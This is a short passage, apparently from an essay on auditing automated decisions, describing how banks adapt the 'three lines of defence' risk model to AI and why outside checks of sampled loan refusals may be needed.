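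Large firms have less excuse for never checking their recruiters, because many already have people who could do it. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said that banks are adapting their "three lines of defence" to AI. In this common arrangement, the staff who run a process control its risks, a separate risk team monitors them, and internal auditors check both. A bank that works this way could have its auditors check a sample of confirmed loan refusals fairly cheaply. The auditors would still work for the bank, so if it earned more by refusing certain customers, someone from outside would need to check the sample too.
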